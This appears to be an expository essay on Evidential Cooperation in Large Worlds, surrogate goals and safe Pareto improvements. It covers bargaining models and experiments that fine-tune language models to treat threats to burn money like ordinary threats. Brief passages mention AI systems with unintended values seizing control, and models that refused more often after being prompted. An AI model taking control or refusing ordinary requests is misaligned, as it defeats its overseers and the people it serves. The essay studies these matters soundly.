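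He makes more use of UDT. In one story, a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells each of Hofstadter's players that 18 of the other 19 will send D. A player's choice is no longer evidence about what the others will do, so EDT recommends D. Nearly everybody therefore defects, and the prediction comes true. The players would have done better to resolve beforehand to send C whatever they heard. Oesterheld therefore recommends updatelessness, and thinks it should also apply to the terms of a compromise. Suppose two agents will share control of a cake machine and don't yet know which flavour it makes. They do best to agree that whoever prefers that flavour will get all the cake. Once they know the flavour, one of them will regret the agreement, but an updateless agent keeps to it.

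Even here, he argues that committing oneself in advance is beneficial, and he credits both Meacham and a writer on LessWrong for this argument. The text therefore shows that he knew UDT and used it, but not that ECL depends on it. He also writes that Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) strongly influenced his account of superrationality. Drescher had already argued that correlated choices can justify helping people who cannot reciprocate. Yudkowsky and Soares also took their transparent version of Newcomb's problem from Drescher, so some of the resemblance between ECL and FDT comes from a shared source.

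CDT supports only a weaker version. A causal decision theorist has reason to commit now to cooperating with any copies that someone later makes of her, because her commitment will cause them to cooperate. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, her future selves in different branches are rather like such copies. But this gives her no reason to cooperate with agents who already exist elsewhere.

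### How strong the correlation has to be

Suppose an agent can either act on her own values, producing 10 units of value for them, or compromise, producing 6 for them and 6 for another value system. One distant counterpart holds those other values and faces the same choice. If both act on their own values, each value system gets 10, and if both compromise, each gets 12.

Compromising costs the agent's values 4, and they gain 6 if the counterpart compromises too. Write P(C | C) for the probability that the counterpart compromises given that she does, and P(C | D) for the probability that it compromises given that she doesn't. Under EDT, she should compromise if

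6 × [P(C | C) − P(C | D)] > 4

The probability that her counterpart compromises if she does must therefore exceed the probability that the counterpart compromises if she doesn't by more than two-thirds. If each is 90% likely to do the same as the other, the difference is 0.8 and she should compromise, but at 80% it is 0.6 and she should not. Oesterheld derives a more general form of this rule, in which the benefit to the other side must exceed the cost divided by the difference between the two probabilities.

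Almost no alien would meet a threshold this high. But the calculation changes when there are many agents on each side. Suppose a million agents hold her values and another million hold the other values. Her choice is evidence about what agents in both groups will choose. By her values, the outcome is worse by 4 for each agent who shares them and switches to compromising, and better by 6 for each agent on the other side who switches.

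| Rise in the chance that each agent with her values compromises | Rise for each agent with the other values | Cost to her values | Gain to her values | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 6,000 | +2,000 |
| 10% | 8% | 400,000 | 480,000 | +80,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 400,000 | 300,000 | −100,000 |

The table leaves out the 4 she loses through her own compromise, which is negligible here. Compromise is now better for her if her correlation with the other side is more than two-thirds of her correlation with her own side. Both correlations can be tiny, as in the first row, because only their ratio matters. If the other side had three times as many agents, the ratio would only need to exceed two-ninths.

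Oesterheld's figure of ten million extra cooperators doesn't settle whether to cooperate, because some of them would share the agent's values and would otherwise have spent everything on those values. He asked whether agents with the same values might be especially strongly correlated, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to make ECL much less important.

### Treutlein's bargaining model

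Even sufficiently correlated agents have to aim at the same compromise without being able to discuss it. Johannes Treutlein modelled this problem in a report he mostly wrote in 2018 and finished in 2023. He treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

He found, as Oesterheld had argued less formally, that unless the agents all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, some of them could do better without anyone doing worse. For example, suppose two agents can each produce 10 for their own values or 11 for the other's. If each counts her own values twice as heavily as the other's, both will choose the 10 and miss the chance to get 11 each.

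It is harder to say what the weights should be. One could put everybody's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up. Oesterheld objects that such a compromise can leave some agents worse off than no compromise at all. If a millionaire and a beggar gave equal weight to each other's wishes, the millionaire would devote half her fortune to the beggar's and get very little back. Treutlein also argues against choosing a compromise merely by rescaling people's values. He suggests that agents might converge on the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of their gains:

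(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two agents get from the compromise, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would have got without it. Suppose they can divide 24 between them and would get 10 each with no deal. An equal split gives gains of 2 and 2, whose product is 4, while a split of 13 to 11 gives gains of 3 and 1, whose product is 3. So the Nash solution is 12 each. Nobody ends up worse off than with no deal, and measuring one agent's values in different units doesn't change the outcome.

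The solution depends on what would happen without a deal. If one agent would have got 14 and the other 6, the solution gives them 16 and 8. Treutlein leaves open how to model what agents would do if they didn't engage in ECL.

Agents also need a reason to carry out their part. In standard game theory, they have none, because each does better by acting on her own values whatever the others do. Treutlein uses a different concept from Spohn, *dependency equilibrium*. It starts from a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions, which can make one player's action evidence about another's. The distribution is an equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected value for her, given that she takes it:

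Σ P(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a*′) × *u*(*a*′, *b*)

The sums run over the other players' possible actions *b*, while *a* is an action that the player takes with positive probability and *a*′ is any alternative. (If she never takes *a*′, the probability of *b* given *a*′ is undefined, so Spohn considers distributions in which she takes it very rarely, and lets that probability shrink towards zero.)

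Suppose that two copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma almost always cooperate, and that whenever one defects, so does the other. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extended an existing theorem to show that the Nash bargaining solution is also a dependency equilibrium.

This makes the compromise consistent with evidential reasoning, but it doesn't show that agents will reach it. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because two players whose choices are independent both do best by defecting. The theorem shows that suitable correlations would sustain the compromise, but not whether distant agents' choices are correlated in that way.

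Treutlein found another difficulty when more than two agents are involved. Suppose three agents together can gain 12, two of them can gain 10 without the third, and nobody can gain anything alone. The Nash solution gives each agent 4, but the two could leave the third out and get 5 each. Treutlein investigated when there is a compromise that no such group would want to leave.

The gains also shrink, and can shrink quickly, as agents become less confident that a partner exists. Suppose each of two agents can produce any amounts *x* for her own values and *y* for the other's as long as *x*² + *y*² = 100. Alone, each produces 10 for herself. If both are certain that the other exists, the best equal compromise is worth 14.1 to each, a gain of 41%. The expected gain falls to 12% if each thinks the other has a 50% chance of existing, and to 0.5% if each thinks the chance is 10%.

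### Whether agents correlate mainly with those who share their values

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) questions the ratio on which the argument depends. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that case, ECL gives people and early AI systems little reason to change what they do, and he thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. CLR's website dates the essay to December 2025, but Jim had already made a similar case in 2023 in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, and called DiGiovanni's version better when posting the piece later.

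The objection is easier to understand given Oesterheld's own principle that an agent's choice is evidence about other agents who have the same reason for acting. Someone who refuses to compromise because she cares intensely about one cause learns mostly about others who care about that cause. The decision to compromise may also depend on values, since an agent whose values are already common has less to gain from it than one whose values are rare.

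Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, had set out both sides in 2023. The argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever a person values, which suggests that her response to it is equally good evidence about everyone who considers it. But her choice may be stronger evidence about agents who are especially like her, and shared values may be part of that likeness. Finnveden was very unsure, but guessed that his choices were at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people with his own. He concluded that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his.

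In the example with equal numbers on both sides, a ratio of 10% is far below the required two-thirds, so the agent should not compromise. She should still help if the other side would gain more than ten times what her own side would lose. If the ratio is 0.1%, ECL recommends helping in almost no cases. DiGiovanni's objection could therefore make ECL unimportant in practice without refuting it.

Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred defended ECL in 2024, in an explainer and a companion post that answered objections. In their main example, one per cent of a million agents share the agent's values, and her choice influences each of them twice as much as it influences each of the others. Each agent can take $1 for her own values or spread $3 equally over everybody's. Taking the $1 is worth about $21 to her values, once she counts the like-minded agents who would do the same, and spreading the $3 is worth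 about $30. Agents with other values are so numerous that spreading the money would still be better if her influence on each of them were only a little over a third of her influence on each like-minded agent. Nguyen and Aldred agreed that the true ratio was highly contested, though Nguyen thought it was high enough.

Their best answer to DiGiovanni's worry is that agents face a more abstract choice, which is whether to commit to helping everyone who engages in ECL. This commitment seems natural to consider, and the question is much the same whatever an agent values, so her answer should be good evidence of how agents with other values will answer. One reader agreed that much depends on this claim and found it somewhat plausible, but was not convinced. An agent can describe the same choice as whether to spend a particular sum on her own cause, and then her values matter a great deal. The reply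 needs a reason to think distant agents will describe their choice in the abstract way.

Updatelessness is another possible solution. If an agent chose a policy as though she didn't yet know which values she would have, she would favour an impartial compromise, however closely she was correlated with agents who share her actual values. Oesterheld appeals to a similar "original position" when he discusses how to set the weights. But relying on updatelessness in this way would make ECL depend much more heavily on an idea from UDT. It would also require the agent to ignore what she cares about, which goes well beyond ignoring how a coin landed.

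Nguyen and Aldred also answered more general objections. One is that a person's choices may be correlated with so many strange and unknown events that she cannot tell whether cooperating does good or harm. They replied that these correlations exist whether or not she takes part in ECL, so they are no special reason to avoid it. Another is that an infinite universe makes every total infinite, so that gaining $2 in each of infinitely many places looks no better than gaining $1 in each. They answered that this is a problem for everyone who cares about the whole universe. That is true, but the argument for ECL relies on a large universe, so its defenders need a solution more than most people do.

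### AI systems and the current status of ECL

Finnveden also examined what ECL would imply for work on AI. Future decision-makers will know much more about which values exist elsewhere, so he thought that people could leave most questions about ECL to them, except where people might soon make mistakes they could not undo. An agent who follows EDT can influence only what she has not yet learned about, so an AI system that gathers certain information too early could destroy opportunities to cooperate. It may be wise to keep early systems from thinking about these topics until people understand them better.

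Finnveden also considered AI systems whose values turn out very different from what their makers intended. If such a system took control, it might still be inclined to seek mutually beneficial deals with alien civilisations. ECL gives people a reason to care about those civilisations, and Finnveden estimated that this could make work on encouraging that inclination 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. He was less sure that people should care about the values of distant AI systems. Their minds and situations probably differ more from ours than those of evolved aliens do, so our choices are weaker evidence about theirs. Even if people should care, he thought this would make preventing an AI takeover only slightly less urgent.

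A reader of Nguyen and Aldred's post doubted that anyone should try to build ECL into AI systems. The reader thought decision theory had too many open problems, and that it would be better to make the systems good at philosophy and let them solve those problems before making such important choices. Nguyen agreed with much of this. She added that one reason she was not working solely on ECL was that none of the existing ideas for acting on it excited her.

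Interest at CLR has declined. CLR's *Overview* states that "ECL is not currently one of our research priorities", without giving a reason. Another version of the page has a longer list of work, which includes eight pieces by Finnveden from 2023, the two posts from 2024, and a podcast interview with Oesterheld from 2025. In 2024 Nguyen and Aldred knew of no organisation that worked specifically on ECL, and could name only CLR, a team at Open Philanthropy and a group at Carnegie Mellon University as places where anyone had studied it. DiGiovanni, looking back on his objection in a forum post, thought it basically held up but considered other mistakes in his community's thinking more important.

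Some people still use the idea. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, published *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which recommends encouraging ECL. The paper concerns goods that many people value a little for moral reasons, such as flourishing civilisations in distant galaxies. Suppose that someone values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as such a shared good. Without ECL, she would spend everything on the simulations. But if spending $1 on the shared good is evidence that many other agents will do the same, she can expect far more of it than her dollar alone could buy. If her choice makes each of them 1% more likely to contribute, she does better by contributing once there are more than about 100,000 of them.

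DiGiovanni's objection has less force here. If her private goal is purely selfish, nobody else in the universe except her exact copies is trying to achieve it. She therefore loses only her own dollar by switching, and even a weak correlation with enough other agents makes up for that. The objection regains its force if her private goal is an ideal that distant agents share, because her choice to give it up is evidence that they will give it up too. Forethought's writers disagree with each other about how closely such values are tied to the way agents make decisions, and so about how much ECL could achieve.

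## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements: from an unpublished idea to tests on language models

Besides ECL, which concerns agents who will never meet, CLR's researchers have studied agents who do meet and might threaten one another. Schwarz and FDT's defenders had argued about whether it is rational to refuse a blackmailer. A *surrogate goal* is meant to make threats less harmful whichever side is right. An agent with a surrogate goal gives in as often as it would without one, but when it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the harm is to something the agent's owner doesn't care about.

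According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at CLR, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017 in the first public post about it. The post was a runner-up for the AI alignment prize, according to an earlier edition of the page. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in "Separation from hyperexistential risk", while looking for a way to stop an AI system from accidentally maximising what its designers most wanted to avoid.

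In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so a death threat might make her pay. She changes her goals so that she also cares very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive. Such spheres don't usually occur naturally, so the new goal rarely interferes with her other goals.

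People can rarely choose what they care about, though Baumann wondered whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work somewhat like surrogate goals. He expected the idea to be more useful for AI systems, whose designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

### A threat with and without a surrogate goal

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. An AI agent makes decisions for Bob's business. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market.

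Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Alice has committed to carrying out the threat, but Bob's agent sometimes suspects she is bluffing, so it gives in only 70% of the time.

Bob now gives his agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

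| What happens | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | −$300 | +$300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice buys the advertisements | −$1,000 | −$100 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns $100 | $0 | −$100 |

The agent still gives in 70% of the time, so Alice's expected gain from either threat is 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100 = $180, and she has the same incentive to threaten Bob as before. Bob's expected loss falls from $510 to $210, entirely because he loses less when his agent refuses.

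Alice loses nothing only because the agent responds to both threats alike. If it reasoned that burning money is harmless and always refused, she would go back to threatening the advertisements. So Bob needs an agent that will sometimes give up $300 of his money to prevent something that wouldn't hurt him.

With these figures Alice has no reason to prefer either threat, but Bob can give her a reason to prefer the surrogate one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni calls a policy *α-concession-equivalent* if the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.1, a threat to burn $100 works as well as a threat to spend $110 on advertisements, so burning money is the cheaper way for Alice to put pressure on Bob. The definition covers only how the agent responds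 to threats, so Bob may not have to change its goals more broadly.

### Commitment or updatelessness

CDT is enough to recommend adopting a surrogate goal, because Bob changes his agent before Alice makes a threat, and the change causes her to threaten something harmless. Strategists analysed such commitments decades before anyone proposed TDT. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as a source on coercion.

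But suppose Bob made his own decisions, followed CDT and had merely promised to treat the two threats alike. Once Alice threatened to burn her money, he would have no reason to keep the promise, and she could predict this. He therefore has to change what he wants or hand the decision to someone who wants something else.

A follower of UDT needs to do neither. She picks the policy that was best before any threat arrived, which may be to take threats against the surrogate seriously, much as she pays the $100 in counterfactual mugging. Baumann pointed this out in 2017. He thought UDT led to "the same conclusions" as changing one's goals, but might be a cleaner way to think about them.

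UDT also helps with an objection that Yudkowsky raised to his own version of the idea. Someone who has changed her goals really dreads the platinum sphere, so she has a reason to protect herself by adopting another surrogate goal, or to delete the first one so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann answered that she could also give herself a strong wish to keep her goals as they are. He added that the problem doesn't seem to arise for a follower of UDT, who never had to change her goals.

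So an agent can carry out the plan either by following UDT or through ordinary commitment. Baumann knew MIRI's work, and Abram Demski of MIRI commented on his draft, but neither Baumann nor CLR traces surrogate goals to UDT. DiGiovanni sets aside whether UDT removes the need for commitments, and treats a resolution to follow UDT as a commitment.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turned the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this is certain no matter how the bargaining would have gone without the change.

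In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each is better off raising an army whatever the other does. But if both raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own.

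The parliaments can make war impossible without knowing what the commissions would have decided. They both forbid their commissions to raise an army, so a country that demands the desert can send only its leader. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by cutting their pay accordingly. Here is the game with illustrative payoffs:

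| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions now act on | What the countries now get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −100 each | −100 each | 5 each |
| One demands, the other refrains | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Both refrain | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |

The commissions face the same choice as before, with the same incentives, so if one of them would have backed down, it still does. If they would have gone to war, two leaders meet in the desert and argue instead.

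To state the definition, write Γ for the original game, Γˢ for the game with the new instructions, and Π(Γ) for whatever happens when the delegates play Γ. Let *u* be the players' real payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, for every player,

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The proof that the desert agreement is an SPI depends on two assumptions about the delegates:

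- They never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the others do, and taking such an option away doesn't affect how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured.

Neither assumption specifies how likely war is. This is the theory's main attraction, because bargainers often disagree about what would happen without a deal. If both parliaments thought war was 50% likely, they could agree to divide the desert by a lottery that both preferred to risking war. But if each expects the other to back down, neither will accept a fair lottery, though both can still accept the new instructions.

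A causal decision theorist can accept the second assumption, though it may sound like subjunctive dependence because it links what the delegates do in one game to what they would have done in another. The parliaments' instructions cause the commissions to play the new game, and the parliaments only predict that the commissions will treat it like the old one, so nobody has to suppose that a decision function gives an output it doesn't give.

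Oesterheld and Conitzer also make each side's new instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise Aliceland could agree to the deal and then tell its commission to send an army. They take this idea from research on *program equilibrium*, in which players choose instructions that can refer to one another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can instruct their delegates to cooperate if the other delegate has the same instruction, and otherwise to defect. Neither player then gains by changing her instruction, so mutual cooperation is stable even for followers of CDT.

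In some games, as with a surrogate goal like Bob's, only one player has to give their delegate new instructions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two robots share a resource, and one guards it closely because the other is tempted to steal. If the owner of the tempted robot commits it not to steal, the other robot no longer needs to stand guard.

### Programs that renegotiate

An SPI guarantees the players at least as much as the default, but they might prefer to do something else. For example, Aliceland's parliament might expect to do best by ordering its commission to demand the desert whatever happens. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for SPIs, because the theory compares the new instructions only with the default and not with every other instruction a player could give.

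DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé tried to close this gap in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They study *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments, their players assign probabilities to what the other side will do, though the probabilities may be badly wrong.

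In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

| Slot on which both agree | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each owner is fairly confident that the other's program will give way to one that always insists on its owner's favourite slot. Each therefore submits such a program, and the owners never meet. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because both are already fixed when they start reading.

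A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to whatever program its owner would have submitted:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its owner's original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would have done against each other.
3. It looks up the improvement that it is willing to accept on that outcome. If the other program proposes the same one, both carry it out.
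4. If the proposals differ, it does what its original program would have done against the other's original program.

If both programs propose Slot 3 whenever the owners would otherwise miss each other, each owner gets 1 instead of nothing. This works whatever the original programs were, so it meets a broader definition of an SPI as a transformation of the players' programs that never leaves anyone worse off and sometimes helps someone.

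DiGiovanni and his co-authors then ask whether each player would *choose* to renegotiate, since she might fear that being willing to compromise will weaken her position. They prove that, in her own judgment, she always does at least as well with some renegotiation program, provided she is sure that others won't punish her for using one. This condition means that if the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, the other program must treat hers just as it would have treated her original.

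The players might still propose different improvements and so have the same dispute again. DiGiovanni and colleagues find a partial solution. Their *Pareto meet minimum* consists of each player's lowest payoff among the outcomes that nobody can improve on without hurting someone. Under assumptions like the earlier one, players always weakly prefer programs that guarantee them at least this much.

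In the scheduling game, Slots 1 and 2 are the outcomes where neither owner can do better without the other doing worse. Each owner's lower payoff from these two slots is 1, so the guarantee is worth 1 to each, which is what Slot 3 provides. An owner whose demand fails gets no more than if she had given in at once, so the fallback doesn't reward her for causing a breakdown.

But the fallback does make it safer for an owner to insist on her favourite slot, because the worst she can get is now 1 rather than 0. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged a related flaw in one of the paper's algorithms, which offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. He thinks the remedy is to offer it only to programs that don't bargain harder against those that renegotiate, but he hasn't yet confirmed formally that this works.

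To enforce such a condition, agents must be able to verify how another program would have responded to a different opponent. DiGiovanni calls these hypothetical responses "verifiable logical counterfactuals". Despite the similar name, they are quite different from the counterfactuals that pose an unsolved problem in FDT. Anyone with a copy of a program can run it on another input and see what it does. In FDT, Fiona has to suppose that her function gives a different output for the *same* input, which no test can show her.

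### Why a threatener might ignore the surrogate

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes Bob's agent cares about it. Once the agent cares, it has a reason to keep this secret, because revealing it would encourage threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce a surrogate goal before adopting it. He also hopes threateners will be able to check an AI system's goals directly, for instance by running a faithful simulation of it. If Alice doesn't believe the agent has the surrogate goal, Bob is no worse off than before, since his agent still responds to threats of advertisements in the usual way.

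She might also threaten both things at once to increase the pressure on him. To avoid this, Baumann suggests a surrogate without an upper limit. If the harm grows with the size of the platinum sphere, a threatener who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the real goal. The surrogate must also be separate from the real goal. If someone who fears being murdered chose "prevent murder" as a surrogate, one death threat would target both.

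Baumann's central requirement is *threatener-neutrality*, which means that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. His first example might encourage extortion, because death threats are illegal but threats to make platinum spheres are not. If a surrogate goal made threats less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting it by targeting what those people originally cared about.

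Neutrality is hard to achieve when Bob doesn't know how much Alice would lose from each kind of threat. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann 2018) identified such private information as one of two main obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) then modelled a threatener who alone knows these losses, including damage to her reputation.

The difficulty appears if some threateners in the earlier example own a newspaper and can run the same advertisements for $60. They won't switch to a threat that costs them $100. Bob could deflect their threats too by making his agent respond as strongly to the burning of $60, but then other threateners could put the same pressure on him for $60 instead of $100. Their threats would become profitable once the agent gave in more than 17% of the time, down from 25%, so they would be more tempted to threaten him.

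A surrogate goal may also fail to deflect threats when other people adopt different ones. If a whole family fears for one member's life and each relative adopts a different surrogate, a threatener may still prefer the original death threat because it puts pressure on all of them at once. Baumann thinks the relatives would need to coordinate so that similar real goals have similar surrogates, but he doesn't know how they would do it.

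Another objection is that people bargain harder when failure would hurt them less. One critic of SPIs describes a merchant whose caravan meets bandits. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, each side ends up with 3, and if it resists, each ends up with −2. The critic then supposes both sides agree that the bandits will come unarmed and the caravan will react as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in, each side now gets 4, and if it resists, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1. The merchant therefore has a reason to send guards who always resist, and bandits who foresee this will bring real weapons.

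Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about this requirement and that people can often meet it. For example, each side could hire a lawyer under a contract that pays her according to the payoffs in the modified game. Even if her client begged her never to give in, the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore him. But Oesterheld admitted that the client could hire a tougher lawyer in the first place.

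Another commenter thought the objection missed the point, because a merchant who adopts an SPI is committing *not* to resist more. The critic accepted that a single very powerful AI system might be able to commit to this. He was more doubtful about many competing firms, since those whose agents happened to bargain harder would tend to do better, even if none of them intended to break the agreement. This seems the most serious of the objections, because nobody can easily observe what someone would have demanded without surrogate goals.

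DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that might reassure the other side:

- *Participation independence*: the agent demands as much as it would have demanded if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent demands as much as it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without foreknowledge independence. Suppose it expects others to use SPIs and so decides to demand 60% of whatever is in dispute. It sticks to 60% even if an opponent refuses to take part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known about the refusal in advance. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' program games, participation independence is enough if the assumption about punishment also holds. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence matters too, but DiGiovanni finds the argument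 for it less clear.

The answer affects when to adopt a surrogate goal. If Bob's agent adopts it before setting its demands, the agent has a reason to keep them moderate, because high demands might provoke threats that it now wants to avoid. Bob doesn't have that reason if he sets the demands first, knowing that the surrogate will protect him.

### Tests on language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believed to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would respond to ordinary threats. Conitzer and Jesse Clifton were among the five authors, and CLR paid for part of the work.

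They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one of them, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. The model could give in or refuse.

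The researchers compared four methods:

- *Prompting*: a single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning*: further training on example answers teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- *Three steps*: one prompt asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, a second asks for a translation into the corresponding ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the translation.
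- *Three steps with a trained translator*: the procedure is the same, but the researchers fine-tune the model for the second step.

In the three-step methods, the model that responds is given only an ordinary threat, with no mention of surrogate goals, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption that delegates play equivalent games the same way holds automatically.

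To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. Let *p* be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat and *q* the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The score is the average of (*q* − *p*)² across the scenarios, so lower is better. If the model gives in to the ordinary threat 40% of the time and to the surrogate 50% of the time, that scenario contributes 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly three percentage points. (The researchers corrected for sampling error, which can make an estimate slightly negative.)

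| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | A little over 5% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse than the others | Over 10% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 separate scenarios in which the model could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, waste its owner's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step method did best in these scenarios because it changes the model's ordinary instructions only if it detects a surrogate threat.

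Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt had less predictable effects. It made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. It didn't lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 far more likely to refuse when researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

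The researchers also found that GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers than from those of the more capable GPT-4. This makes sense because the aim was to preserve how GPT-3.5 already responded to threats, not to improve its responses.

These results show that a designer can get a model to treat two differently worded threats alike. They don't show that threats would move to the surrogate, because nobody in the experiment had to decide which threat to make. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts before testing, because some models tended never to give in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and the models were well behind the best available when the paper appeared.

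Real disputes are also more complicated than these scenarios. A business owner could respond to hostile advertisements with advertisements of his own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat might also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat doesn't affect. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

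### How often safe Pareto improvements exist

An SPI has to preserve the structure of the original game while improving its outcomes, which is impossible in many games. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tried to make SPIs possible in more games by using *token games*. Each player secretly writes a word on a piece of paper, and they all reveal their words at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have already committed to actions that depend on which words are revealed.

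In their example, two players play Chicken. Each can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so he would never do it by default. In the token game, the players write "dare" or "swerve" and can also promise each other payments.

| Words on the papers | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players do |
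|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | First dares, second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | First dares, second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | First dares, second concedes, first pays 4 |

Every payoff *v* in ordinary Chicken becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to write "dare" as they had to dare in the original game. This is why they keep a 5/12 chance of a crash, although they could easily agree to avoid one. If the outcome when both write "dare" were any less bad, its payoff would no longer fit the formula, and the players might write "dare" more often than they would have dared in the original game.

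The improvement depends on the option to concede. Without it, the players can get at most 6 between them, and every outcome except the crash already gives them 6. Any change that helped one player in those outcomes would hurt the other, so those payoffs have to stay the same. A formula of this kind that keeps two different payoffs fixed also keeps all the others fixed, including the payoff from crashing.

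Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players commit to destroying some of their own winnings. This can create an SPI where none existed, because keeping the incentives in proportion may require making an outcome less good. They prove that in two-player games with this ability, an SPI that preserves the game's structure exists in only two cases. In the first, the players can improve on every outcome they might reach by default. In the second, they can improve on all but one payoff pair, which must be the best available for at least one player, and that player must have some other possible payoff.

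Their most powerful addition is an outsider who bets on the result. The players sell her a contract whose value depends on what the papers show. If both write "dare", they could pay her instead of crashing. Both daring would then be just as bad for them as before, and she would pay them in advance for the chance of receiving this money. With such contracts, SPIs exist in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

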